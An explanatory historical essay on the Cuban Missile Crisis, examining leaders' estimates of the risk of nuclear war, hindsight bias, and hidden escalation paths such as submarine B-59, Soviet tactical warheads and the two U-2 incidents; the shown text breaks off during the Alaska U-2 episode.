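# Why paths to nuclear war are hard to foresee, and how hindsight distorts judgments of past crises

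## What happened in October 1962, and how dangerous did the leaders think it was?

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962. It began when American officials discovered that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, and its acute phase ended thirteen days later when he agreed to remove them. Many historians regard it as the closest the two countries came to nuclear war. Much of what they know about its dangers came out only decades later, from Soviet archives, declassified American records and conferences of former officials. The people who managed the crisis had to judge how close they were to nuclear war without knowing several of the ways one could have started. People who look back on the crisis know that no nuclear war followed, which makes it harder for them to judge how dangerous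 it was.

An escalation path is a chain of events, each made possible by the one before, that leads from a crisis to the use of a nuclear weapon. This can happen without any leader choosing nuclear war. Inadvertent escalation is a worsening of a conflict that neither leadership intended, as when a local commander fires on a plane that his government wanted to leave alone. Nuclear war is a standard example of a tail risk, the chance of a very unlikely and very damaging outcome. Tail risks are hard to judge afterwards because the outcome usually hasn't happened. Hindsight bias also affects these judgments. It is the tendency to judge an event, in this case the peaceful settlement of 1962, as more predictable after learning that it happened.

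### The thirteen days

An American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October. Two mornings later, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy brought the news to Kennedy's bedroom (Morgan, 2023, *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*). Kennedy picked a small group of officials, later called ExComm (the Executive Committee of the National Security Council), and had them deliberate in secret until 22 October. He had publicly warned Moscow against putting offensive missiles in Cuba, and on the first day he told the group that doing nothing after such a warning would itself be dangerous. "Then I think our risks increase," he said in a taped remark quoted in Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*.

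The advisers argued mainly over an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade. An air strike would be quick, but some in the military admitted that it might miss some of the missiles, and its advocates expected a landing would have to follow. An invasion would certainly remove the missiles but would kill Soviet soldiers. A blockade would shed the least blood but leave the missiles already in Cuba in place. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, and the diplomat Alexis Johnson proposed trying the options in turn, starting with the least violent. The navy would blockade the island first. If that failed, aircraft would destroy the air defenses and then the missile sites, and if that failed too, troops would land.

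Kennedy announced the blockade on television on 22 October. He called it a "quarantine" because government lawyers doubted that a country could legally blockade another without declaring war. More than 100,000 American troops gathered in south Florida for a possible invasion (Katzenstein, 2025, *The Missiles of 1962*). On 24 October word reached Washington that Soviet ships had turned back from the quarantine line, though Soviet crews in Cuba were still rushing to finish the missile bases.

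On the evening of Friday 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a conciliatory letter. On Saturday morning he broadcast a stiffer demand, that the United States promise not to invade Cuba and also remove its Jupiter intermediate-range nuclear missiles from Turkey. The same day Soviet forces in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot. Kennedy decided not to attack the launch site in response. He answered the Friday letter by offering a pledge not to invade if the Soviet missiles were removed from Cuba. His brother Robert, the attorney general, privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would go as well, a concession that Washington kept secret. Khrushchev accepted on the morning of Sunday 28 October. The two governments argued for some weeks more about Soviet bombers in Cuba and about inspections, but the danger of an immediate American attack had passed.

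### What the participants thought the odds were

The best-known estimate is Kennedy's. He put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even", a phrase that his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, published in a 1965 biography after Kennedy's death. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compares it with other participants' estimates and interprets them all as estimates of the risk of war with the Soviet Union. Such a war might not have turned nuclear. If Kennedy had thought that war was 40 percent likely and that one such war in four would turn nuclear, he would have put the chance of nuclear war at 10 percent. He left no estimate of how likely a war was to turn nuclear, so his figure may be closer than it looks to the much lower ones that other advisers gave.

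Sorensen was also a partisan witness. Morgan places his book among the insider accounts that presented Kennedy as the hero who made the Soviets back down, and Bernstein accuses Sorensen and other memoirists of writing uncritical history and, on some points, knowingly deceiving readers. A high estimate of the risk of war also makes Kennedy look better for having avoided it. This does not prove that Sorensen misreported the remark. Graham Allison, the political scientist who wrote the most influential study of the crisis, accepted it in Foreign Affairs' *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50* and added that later discoveries had not made war seem any less likely. But the figure rests on one loyal aide's report of what Kennedy told him.

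Bundy's estimate was one in a hundred. Hellman takes this figure from a 1997 magazine article by Thomas Blanton, published 35 years after the crisis. Bundy seems to have meant the risk of nuclear war, because he told a reporter much the same thing in 1989 without giving a number. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*, he thought the risk of nuclear war was greater in 1962 than at any time before or since, but still fairly small. In a later interview, published by the National Security Archive, he called the crisis the most dangerous moment of the Cold War because both sides were in unfamiliar territory.

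In 1987 a group of scholars met Kennedy's surviving advisers to go over the crisis, and the old disagreements came back. Nye, one of the scholars, reports in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50* (2012) that McNamara, the secretary of defense in 1962, recalled thinking at the time that the chance of nuclear war might be one in fifty, and growing more cautious as the days went by. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary during the crisis, put it at about zero. *On the Brink* (Blight and Welch, 1989) quotes him as saying, "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange". General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had also thought the risk was low.

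These estimates followed the divide between the hawks, who had favored more military pressure, and the doves, who had favored restraint. Dillon had been willing to push the Soviets harder than McNamara was. Taylor complained that Washington had let them off too easily and should have removed Fidel Castro from power. It is hard to say whether the hawks wanted to press harder because they thought the risk was low, or remembered the risk as low twenty-five years later because they had wanted to press harder. Hellman gives a similar warning about all the estimates, since participants sometimes had motives to play the danger down and at other times to play it up.

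McNamara's recollections are hard to reconcile. He put the chance of nuclear war at one in fifty, but in a 1986 book he wrote that he had feared he "might never live to see another Saturday night", which people don't usually fear at those odds. Katzenstein, drawing on Blight's psychological study of the crisis, argues that at its height the participants stopped weighing how probable nuclear war was and responded to the mere possibility of it. On this account, McNamara felt the dread in 1962 and arrived at the one-in-fifty estimate later, when he was calmer and had time to reconstruct what he must have thought.

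Nitze's estimate is the most puzzling. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner who worked for ExComm's staff groups in October 1962, attributes to him a figure of one in ten. The figure appears in a passage about all-out war, which Milan reprints in *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Yet when asked in a March 1986 television interview how close the two sides had come to nuclear war, Nitze said he had thought at the time "we were not coming very close to it" (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Paul Nitze, 1986*, 1986). The statements do not necessarily contradict each other, because Nitze added that American superiority had reduced the risks "not to zero", and a man may call one chance in ten "not very close". But he was also using the crisis in 1986 to argue that the United States needed military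 superiority over the Soviet Union and no longer had it, and a safe crisis suited that argument better than a dangerous one.

In the same passage as Nitze's figure, Ellsberg gives another, one in a hundred, without saying whose it was. Others attribute that number to Bundy, so he may be the source, but a match between two round numbers is weak evidence.

These figures all appeared in print after the crisis ended peacefully, most of them decades later, and none is a forecast written down during the thirteen days. Hindsight bias may therefore have shaped each one.

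### Why some estimates were low and others high

Nitze gave the fullest argument for a low estimate of the danger. The United States had clear conventional superiority around Cuba and could have invaded whenever it liked. It also had far more nuclear weapons, about 27,000 to the Soviets' 3,000 by Bernstein's count. Bernstein estimates that the Americans could have launched about 3,000 in a first salvo and the Soviets about 250. A Soviet leader who answered force with force would therefore lose locally and then lose much more in a general war. Nitze considered the Soviets careful, conservative and very rational, and concluded that they would back down. If they did react, he expected them to move against the missiles in Turkey and Italy or to blockade West Berlin again, but he thought even that unlikely.

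*America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, traces the same conviction through the Berlin crisis of 1961, when he had also expected Moscow to yield to American strength and Khrushchev had dropped his ultimatum. By October 1962, Nitze thought that experience had supported his theory. He later said that he had not shared Kennedy's worry about pushing too hard and "was convinced we ought to push them hard".

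McNamara drew the opposite lesson from the same numbers, as he explained in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Robert McNamara, 1986* (1986). By his count, the United States had some 6,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union some 300. Pentagon studies had found that even an American first strike would leave the Soviets enough warheads to do unacceptable damage. A handful of surviving warheads would kill millions of Americans, and no responsible president would accept that. Having more warheads therefore gave the United States no usable advantage, and Kennedy could not count on Khrushchev to act as if it did.

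McNamara worried more about how people behave in a crisis. He said that officials playing a war game in a quiet room rarely order the use of nuclear weapons, because the responsibility is so clear in their minds. In a confrontation, they are frightened and have too little information, some of it false. These problems "act in multiplication", so that each makes the others worse. As an example, he cited the Korean airliner that a Soviet commander shot down in 1983 with 269 people on board. He believed nobody in the Politburo had made that decision.

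Khrushchev had made a similar point in his letter of 26 October. He asked Kennedy not to pull on the ends of a rope with "the knot of war" tied in it, because the harder they both pulled, the tighter the knot would become, until even the man who had tied it could not undo it. In this image, neither man decides to go to war, but each pulls for his own good reasons and both lose the ability to stop. Michael Dobbs, a journalist who researched the crisis in American, Russian and Cuban sources, similarly concluded much later that the danger lay less in what Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted than in unpredictable events that neither could fully control.

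Both camps agreed that neither leader wanted a nuclear war, but they differed on whether that was enough to prevent one. Bundy thought it very nearly was. He told the Los Angeles Times that the risk had been small because Kennedy and Khrushchev were both painfully aware of the consequences. His low estimate did not rely on Nitze's argument about nuclear superiority, and Nitze complained in 1986 that Bundy gave superiority no credit for the outcome. Fear of nuclear war on both sides makes a deliberate attack less likely, but it does much less to prevent a war that starts with a frightened officer, a misread signal or an order that arrives late.

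A low estimate of the risk of nuclear war did not have to lead to bold action. Ellsberg records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had calculated that an American first strike on the Soviet Union, its allies and China would kill roughly 600 million people. A one in a hundred chance of that outcome means an expected toll of six million deaths. Bundy, who put the risk at one in a hundred, still called the crisis the most dangerous moment of the Cold War. Dillon and Taylor could recommend more pressure because they treated a very small chance as if it were zero.

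### Fearing war and seeing how it would start

Nye reports that Dillon was willing to take more risks because he did not see how the situation could possibly have led to nuclear war. It is easy to go from seeing no path to war to believing that none exists, and Dillon was not alone in seeing no path. Katzenstein writes that the economist Thomas Schelling, whose theory of bargaining under nuclear threat had reached Kennedy's desk the year before, felt exuberant as the crisis broke because he expected a humiliating defeat for Khrushchev. Schelling could not understand the anxiety around the president. Shortly afterwards, the film director Stanley Kubrick asked him for a believable way in which a nuclear war might begin, and Schelling told him that he could not think of one.

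The frightened advisers were often no better at describing the path to nuclear war. Blight searched the secret tapes of the meetings for what he calls McNamara's fear, the dread that he and his colleagues would find no acceptable way out before a limited war over Cuba got out of control. In Blight's judgment, McNamara's phrase "damned dangerous" was as close as anyone in such a discussion could come to naming nuclear war. McNamara and others felt that events were dragging them toward something, but they did not say how the last steps would happen.

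American officials did work out some of the paths to nuclear war. A planning paper of 18 October, which Nitze kept in his files, traced one almost to the end. Air strikes on Cuba would probably grow into an invasion, which would kill Soviet soldiers. Moscow would then find it hard to resist retaliating, preferably against the missile bases in Turkey. That would kill Americans, and from there it would be "very difficult to avoid an escalation into general nuclear war". Nitze still believed that the Soviets would give way at the second or third step.

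On the afternoon of 22 October, hours before his speech, Kennedy worried that American officers in Turkey might launch their Jupiter missiles on their own authority if they thought Soviet missiles were on the way. He told Nitze to have the Joint Chiefs repeat the order that nobody could fire without the president's permission. Nitze replied that the existing chain of command made this unnecessary. Kennedy said he did not think they should accept the Chiefs' word on it. Nitze objected again that he and McNamara had already gone over the matter with the officers concerned, and Kennedy answered, "Well, let's do it again, Paul."

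Bernstein writes that nobody in ExComm dwelled on the likelihood of catastrophic error, and that the group usually assumed that it could manage the crisis and that subordinates would follow orders. In the exchange of 22 October, the president himself raised the possibility of this kind of error, but the official who had to act on his worry thought it unnecessary, which supports Bernstein's account.

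McNamara did something similar with the navy. By his own account, twenty-four years later, he asked Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, what would happen when a Soviet ship reached the quarantine line. Anderson said the navy would hail it, probably in English. McNamara asked what would happen if nobody on board spoke English. Anderson said the navy would signal with flags, fire a warning shot across the bow and, if the ship kept going, put a shot through its rudder. McNamara asked what kind of ship it was and what such a shot would do. Anderson answered that it was a tanker and might catch fire. McNamara ordered that nobody fire at anything without his personal permission, and told Anderson that he would not give it before talking to the president. Memory may have added to the scene, but it shows McNamara working out, step by step, how a language problem could lead to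 a burning ship, and then acting to prevent it.

Nitze was there and sided with McNamara on the question of control, but he did not share the fear behind McNamara's position. With American naval superiority on the spot, he recalled, "no great disaster could come from some improper action on our part". He was not worried about the Soviet submarines near Cuba either, which the navy had found and forced to the surface, "so they were not a threat". No one in Washington knew in 1962 that those submarines carried nuclear torpedoes.

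The Americans could trace paths to nuclear war that involved things they knew about, such as their missiles in Turkey, their destroyers, and Berlin, where Kennedy kept expecting the Soviet reply. Kennedy had a general suspicion of his own chain of command, and he could act on it by repeating an order about the Jupiters because he knew where they were and who held them. He could not do the same with a Soviet submarine captain. A vague fear of losing control applied to that case too, but ExComm could not tell from it which action to avoid.

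### Ellsberg's claim

Ellsberg's account centers on this gap. According to *Nuclear War Planning & Study of Crises*, a page on his website, he specialized in the command and control of nuclear weapons and drafted guidance for the American war plans in 1961. In October 1962 he served on two of the three working groups that reported to ExComm, and in 1964 he carried out a highly classified study of the crisis. In *The Doomsday Machine* he concludes from that study and from later Soviet disclosures that the risks were higher than any earlier account had found.

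Ellsberg argues that Kennedy and Khrushchev were both determined to avoid nuclear war, more so than most people around them realized, but that events slipped out of their control. In his judgment, the slide to all-out war would very likely have begun on Sunday afternoon if Khrushchev had not abruptly withdrawn his missiles that morning, without waiting for an official American reply to his Saturday proposal. It had not begun earlier partly because of luck. One officer on a Soviet submarine overruled two others, and Cuban anti-aircraft gunners, who were firing at live targets for the first time, kept missing, though they were improving by the hour. Ellsberg therefore puts the danger on that Saturday far above one in a hundred and above Nitze's one in ten, though he gives no number of his own. He adds that neither he nor any other American knew the reasons for this higher estimate "for thirty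 and in some cases forty years".

A low estimate can be wrong even if its arithmetic is right, because it includes only the paths to war that the estimator can see. At a conference in Havana in 1992, McNamara learned that Soviet forces in Cuba had possessed tactical nuclear weapons, and he told the participants that an American invasion would have led to nuclear war with a probability of 99 percent. Katzenstein rightly mocks the precision of that figure, but suppose it is roughly correct. Then McNamara's earlier estimate of one in fifty for the whole crisis could be right only if the chance of an invasion was about one in fifty or less, at a time when more than 100,000 troops were waiting in Florida. If the chance of an invasion was one in ten, the chance of nuclear war by that path alone was about one in ten.

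Some facts that the estimators lacked also suggest that the danger was lower than they thought. Only about half of Kennedy's senior advisers knew that he had agreed to give up the Jupiters, and a president willing to trade is less likely to invade. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had about 75 intercontinental missiles when it probably had between 20 and 44, which gave Khrushchev more reason to retreat than even Nitze supposed. Bundy learned of the smaller Soviet missile force at a conference in Moscow and told the Los Angeles Times that it had not fundamentally changed his view. Ellsberg is right only if the hidden dangers outweigh these reassurances, which depends on how close each danger came to getting a nuclear weapon fired.

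## Which routes to nuclear use could the leaders not see?

The case that the leaders underestimated the danger rests mostly on four escalation paths. Three opened on Saturday 27 October. A Soviet submarine captain reportedly called for his nuclear torpedo while American destroyers were hunting him. Soviet troops in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's permission. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska, and American interceptors carrying nuclear missiles took off to meet it. The fourth path stayed open for weeks. If American forces had landed in Cuba, Soviet troops might have used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against forces on or near a battlefield.

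Each leader could see parts of these chains of events, but neither could see the whole of any one. The evidence for them varies: the loss of the U-2 over Cuba is among the best-documented events of the crisis, while the story of the submarine depends on a few men's memories, some of them second-hand.

### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Bay, on the Arctic coast, on 1 October, bound for the Cuban port of Mariel. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one with a nuclear warhead. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack holed the hull, above or below the waterline. The US Navy had been tracking the submarines' compressed radio transmissions since late September and had worked out that they were heading for Cuba, but it did not know what they carried.

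ExComm recognized that the submarines were dangerous. On 24 October, the day the quarantine took effect, Kennedy and his advisers discussed them and the navy's new procedure for making them surface. American ships would drop four or five small explosive charges, which the navy considered harmless, and the submarine was supposed to surface on an easterly course. Robert Kennedy remembered his brother asking whether they could avoid "having our first exchange with a Russian submarine". Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who had sailed on B-59, one of the four boats, quoted that line to a Moscow audience in 1997 (*Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*).

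The State Department sent the surfacing procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, so Washington had some reason to think that Soviet crews would recognize the signal. The submarine captains said in later interviews that the procedure never reached them. Officials in Moscow could have explained the signal, but the men who heard the explosions did not know what they meant.

By 27 October a hunting group led by the aircraft carrier Randolph had cornered B-59. The navy's tactic was to keep a diesel submarine under water until its batteries and air ran out. According to the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, by the head of the radio-interception team on board, the temperature reached 45 to 50 degrees Celsius in most compartments and 60 in the engine room. Carbon dioxide rose to a dangerous level, and the duty officers fainted one after another. Orlov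 compared the explosions of the American charges to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer. John Peterson, an American officer who took part in the hunt, acknowledged at a conference in 2002 that the charges might have sounded very different from below. The boat's communications with Moscow were unreliable, and Arkhipov recalled that the crews got what news they had from snatches of American public radio.

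In the best-known version of the story, three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire, and two agreed but one refused. Reif's *13 days* (2012) tells it this way. The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) names the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, as the one who sided with the captain. It adds that the consent of those two would normally have been enough, and that Arkhipov was on board only by coincidence. Ellsberg gives a similar account.

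The National Security Archive (2022) published a different account, relying heavily on a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, the captain of one of the other three submarines. In this version, the dangerous moment came after B-59 surfaced on the night of 27 October to charge its batteries. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower with Arkhipov and was blinded by searchlights from American planes passing 20 to 30 meters overhead. He thought the Americans were attacking and war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and for the crew to prepare torpedo number one, the nuclear one, but he could not get below quickly because a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. B-59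 signaled to the Americans to stop their provocations, finished charging its batteries and later dived and escaped.

Orlov's published recollection matches neither version. He says Savitsky gave the order under water, after an explosion stronger than the earlier ones. In his account, Savitsky was furious and could not reach the General Staff, so he summoned the officer assigned to the nuclear torpedo and told him to make it ready, shouting that the war might already have started. Savitsky then consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, controlled his anger and decided to surface. Orlov does not mention a vote or say what either man advised.

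Arkhipov and Ketov agree about the scene on the tower but not about what Savitsky did there. In Ketov's account, the dazzled captain ordered a dive and a nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov told the Moscow audience that the searchlights had hurt Savitsky's eyes so badly that he could not give any orders, and that by the time he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the boat. Arkhipov mentioned a dive only as something that could have happened. If the commander had dived on instinct after the first burst of fire, he said, nobody below would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at them or beside them.

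Nobody who left an account of Savitsky's order saw what happened on the tower. Savitsky had died before the 1997 conference. Arkhipov, the only surviving witness, never publicly mentioned the order or his own part in stopping it. Orlov was elsewhere on board, as were Anatoly Leonenko, who commanded one of the torpedo units, and Viktor Mikhailov, who headed the navigation group. Leonenko and Mikhailov both later confirmed that Savitsky had called for the torpedo. Ketov gave the most detailed account of the tower, fifty years later, but he had been on another submarine. He presumably heard the story from Savitsky or Arkhipov, since the captains prepared their report on the voyage together that December.

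The December 1962 report contains nothing about an incident on B-59. The National Security Archive concludes that the captains meant to keep it secret, which is plausible, since an officer who had nearly started a nuclear war on his own initiative could expect little sympathy in Moscow. But the report would also have omitted an incident that had not happened or had seemed minor at the time. Arkhipov's silence in 1997 is a little more informative. He was angry about a newspaper article that had revealed the story, and he considered the article part of a plot to discredit the armed forces. But he did not deny the story, and he told his audience that the crucial question about B-59 was why it had not used its weapons.

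American ships' logs confirm that destroyers dropped practice charges and that the submarine surfaced on the evening of 27 October. Savitsky probably lost his temper and called for the nuclear torpedo, since several men who had served on the boat reported it. The blocked stairway and Arkhipov's intervention are less certain. None of these accounts supports the claim that the officers voted. Savitsky may have called for the torpedo twice, once under water and once on the tower, but a simpler explanation is that he gave the order once and people later misremembered or misreported where.

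In all of these versions, several steps remained between Savitsky's order and a nuclear explosion. The crew had to receive the order, dive, prepare the torpedo and fire it, and any of them might have had second thoughts. Savitsky would also have exceeded his oral instructions, because the Americans had not holed the hull. Nobody knows what Kennedy would have done after a nuclear explosion among his destroyers. In his speech of 22 October he had promised full retaliation against the Soviet Union for any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere. He had not mentioned nuclear torpedoes fired in the Atlantic, because nobody in Washington knew that the Soviet submarines there carried them. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines in the Cuban missile crisis*, concludes that difficult conditions may have led Soviet commanders to consider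 using their nuclear torpedoes on more than one occasion, so B-59 may not have been the only boat on which these steps began.

### Tactical nuclear weapons and an American invasion

The Soviet force in Cuba had nuclear weapons for fighting on the island as well as missiles that could reach American cities. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 98 tactical warheads: 80 for FKR cruise missiles with a range of about 110 miles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets, and 6 bombs for Il-28 aircraft. These figures match the telegram of 20 November in which Malinovsky (1962), the Soviet defense minister, ordered the weapons home.

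Some of the 98 tactical warheads were still aboard ship when the crisis reached its height. Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, counts 90 warheads unloaded from one ship on 4 October, of which 36 were for medium-range missiles and 54 were tactical. A second ship brought 68 more in the last week of October, 24 for longer-range missiles that never arrived and 44 tactical. Soviet troops unloaded these 44 on the nights of 26, 27 and 28 October, after Khrushchev had begun turning back the ships that carried the remaining big missiles. He was preparing to give up the missiles Kennedy had complained about and keep the tactical weapons, which Kennedy did not know about.

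By 25 October American analysts had reconnaissance photographs of Luna launchers, which can fire either conventional or nuclear warheads. Planners discounted the possibility that nuclear warheads were on the island or that the Soviets would use them. Pentagon staff estimated that an invasion would cause about 18,500 American casualties, but they did expect "heavy losses" if the Soviets used nuclear weapons. Analysts made a worse mistake about the cruise missiles. They took them for Sopkas, which are conventional coastal defense missiles, and so never realized that the American naval base at Guantanamo, on Cuba's southeastern coast, was a likely target for a nuclear strike if the United States invaded.

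Historians no longer seriously dispute the number of warheads, but they still disagree about whether General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, could have used them on his own authority. Giving a commander that authority in advance is called predelegation. In early September 1962 the Defense Ministry drafted an order that would have let Pliyev use tactical nuclear weapons against an American landing if he lost contact with Moscow, but Malinovsky never signed it. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, says the draft also required that all other means of defense had failed.

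General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the Soviet deployment, said in 1992 that the draft put in writing what Malinovsky had already told commanders in person before they left for Cuba. Many Soviet officers who served there later said they had received the same instructions. The National Security Archive gives this testimony some weight and points out that the United States had a very similar policy at the time. Norris treats the predelegation as fact and writes that Khrushchev withdrew it after Kennedy's speech of 22 October. Kramer argues that Pliyev never had the authority during the crisis, because Malinovsky had declined to sign the only order that would have granted it. *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, describes the evidence as incomplete and says the real disagreement is about the weeks before 22 October.

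The record is clearer from 22 October, when Malinovsky ordered Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion with Soviet and Cuban forces, excluding the nuclear warheads and the strategic missile units. According to Kramer, this cable and a second one three days later prohibited any use of nuclear weapons without explicit permission. On 26 October Pliyev apparently asked for permission to move warheads closer to their missiles and for authority to prepare the tactical ones for launch if the Americans landed. His cable has not come to light, and Kramer reconstructs it from the reply and from what former officials said later. The reply survives as *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962), which uses the two men's code names. In it, Malinovsky told Pliyev, "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons" without orders from Moscow.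 He listed missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas and aircraft, but not the nuclear torpedoes, which were on submarines that Pliyev did not command.

This telegram is weak evidence for Gribkov's claim. The National Security Archive reads it as indirect support, because Moscow would hardly have forbidden something so firmly unless it feared that commanders believed they were allowed to do it. That is possible, but Malinovsky was answering a general who had just asked for more freedom, which is reason enough for a firm refusal, and the word "confirm" refers to a ban already in force. The ban doesn't count against Gribkov either, because his claim is about what Malinovsky had told the commanders before they sailed.

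The dispute matters less than its prominence suggests, because an American invasion was most likely after 22 October, and even Norris agrees that by then Pliyev had no authority of his own to use nuclear weapons. The danger then depended on whether Soviet officers would have obeyed the ban with American troops coming ashore, and whether Moscow would have lifted it.

Kramer's evidence on the first point is mixed. The tactical warheads had no technical locks, so only procedure prevented a launch, but the procedure was demanding. Nikolai Beloborodov, who was in charge of the warheads, said that the missile officers needed orders from the General Staff and that his own officers needed separate special codes before they could release any warheads. He insisted that none left storage during the crisis. Gribkov claimed in 1994 that Pliyev had ordered some moved without permission, but admitted to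 Kramer later that year that he could not be certain. A general acting without permission would have needed many people to break the rules with him, though in a battle some of them might have. Pliyev had already shown that he wanted the restrictions eased.

Kramer believes that Khrushchev had no intention of ordering nuclear use whatever happened to Cuba. He bases this on Khrushchev's reply to Fidel Castro, who had cabled him on 26 October urging a nuclear strike on the United States if the Americans invaded. But no invasion had happened when Khrushchev wrote that reply. The National Security Archive reports that on 22 October the Presidium, the top Soviet leadership, discussed using tactical nuclear weapons against a landing. It concludes that Soviet troops would very probably have used them in their first salvo. That estimate is too high, given the ban and the procedures for releasing warheads,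 and so is McNamara's 99 percent. But a landing would have put American marines within range of dozens of nuclear weapons held by frightened men who might have lost contact with Moscow, so Khrushchev's reply to Castro is not enough reason to think nuclear use would have been unlikely.

Events did not get that far because Kennedy did not invade, but he was under pressure to attack. According to McNamara's essay in Arms Control Today's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002), the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended on the afternoon of 27 October that the air force strike on Monday 29 October and that troops land seven days later. He says most of the president's civilian advisers agreed. The week between the two would have given Khrushchev time to settle or to send Pliyev new orders. It would also have given American bombers time to cut Pliyev's communications, the situation the unsigned order was written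 to cover.

This path stayed open after the settlement of 28 October. The tactical warheads were still in Cuba, and Soviet leaders at first planned to leave them there and eventually hand the weapons over to Cuban forces. Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's deputy, spent most of November in Havana negotiating with Castro. Castro had ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft, and had told Cuba's representative at the United Nations that Cuba possessed tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. Mikoyan changed his mind and advised Moscow to take all the warheads back. To soften the blow, he told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law, which he had most likely made up, forbade the transfer of nuclear weapons to other countries. The last warheads left on 1 December aboard a cargo ship, and American intelligence did not know what it was carrying.

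### The shootdown over Cuba

On the morning of 27 October, Soviet forces shot down Major Rudolf Anderson's U-2 over eastern Cuba. Soviet troops in Cuba had orders to fire only on attacking aircraft, and Anderson was taking photographs. McNamara, relying on Gribkov and others, says that Stepan Grechko, a general under Pliyev, gave permission to fire at the urging of the Cubans.

Officials in Washington and Moscow both blamed the wrong people. McNamara's colleagues thought the attack was a deliberate escalation. Kramer writes that nobody in Moscow was quite sure what had happened, but that Khrushchev and most of the others thought Castro had ordered Soviet troops to fire. Neither government suspected that a Soviet general had made the decision himself. That was the most worrying of the three possibilities, because it meant that Khrushchev's orders did not bind his own officers.

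Earlier in the week, ExComm had agreed that if the Soviets or Cubans shot down a U-2, American aircraft would attack the anti-aircraft site responsible. The plan assumed that someone in authority would have chosen to shoot and would understand the attack as punishment. After the shootdown on Saturday, Kennedy postponed the attack but left the option open in case the shooting continued. If he had followed the plan, American bombs would have killed Soviet soldiers because of an order Khrushchev had not given, and Khrushchev would have had to decide whether to retaliate.

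That evening Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who reported the conversation to Moscow at once. In *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962), Kennedy says that the military is demanding that the president arm the reconnaissance planes and "respond to fire with fire", and that the government will have to do so. Kennedy was bargaining, and it suited him to present his brother as a reasonable man under pressure from impatient generals. But the Joint Chiefs had in fact recommended a general attack only hours earlier.

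Moscow tried to prevent a second incident. On 28 October Malinovsky (1962) sent Pliyev a telegram that refers to an order not to use the S-75, the type of missile that had brought Anderson down. He also told Pliyev to keep his fighters on the ground so that they would not run into American reconnaissance planes. These orders could restrain Soviet crews but not the Cuban gunners, who were shooting at low-flying aircraft on their own government's authority.

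Of the four paths, this one has the strongest evidence for what happened. The pilot died, Malinovsky's telegrams survive, and Soviet air-defense officers who took part have published their accounts. Only what would have come next is uncertain. An attack on one missile site would not by itself have led to the use of a nuclear weapon, but it could have started the sequence that the Joint Chiefs wanted, an air strike followed by a landing, and so brought American troops within range of the tactical weapons. Treating the shootdown and the tactical weapons as two separate dangers therefore partly counts the same danger twice.

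### The U-2 over the Soviet far northeast

At about the time of the shootdown, a second U-2 strayed over the Soviet Union, which neither leader wanted. Its pilot, Charles Maultsby, had taken off from Alaska to collect air samples near the North Pole, a routine way of learning about Soviet nuclear tests. He was steering by the stars, but the northern lights made them hard to see. On the way back he took a wrong course and flew over the Chukotka peninsula, the part of the Soviet Union closest to Alaska.

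Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off to protect him. Dobbs found that the American interceptors were carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles, which Air Force crews had loaded when the alert level rose. The missiles were meant for Soviet bombers coming over the Arctic, and Norris counts interceptors armed with them among the normal air defenses of North America. Once airborne, an interceptor pilot could fire one without anyone else's help. If he had met Soviet fighters over the Bering Strait, he would have had to fire a nuclear missile or none at all.

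McNamara instead feared that the Soviets would take the intruder for a reconnaissance plane photographing targets just before an American attack. That fear was reasonable, because the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and long-range missiles, was at DEFCON 2, the alert level just below readiness for war. Soviet radar operators who saw the plane cross their border had no way of knowing that its pilot was lost.

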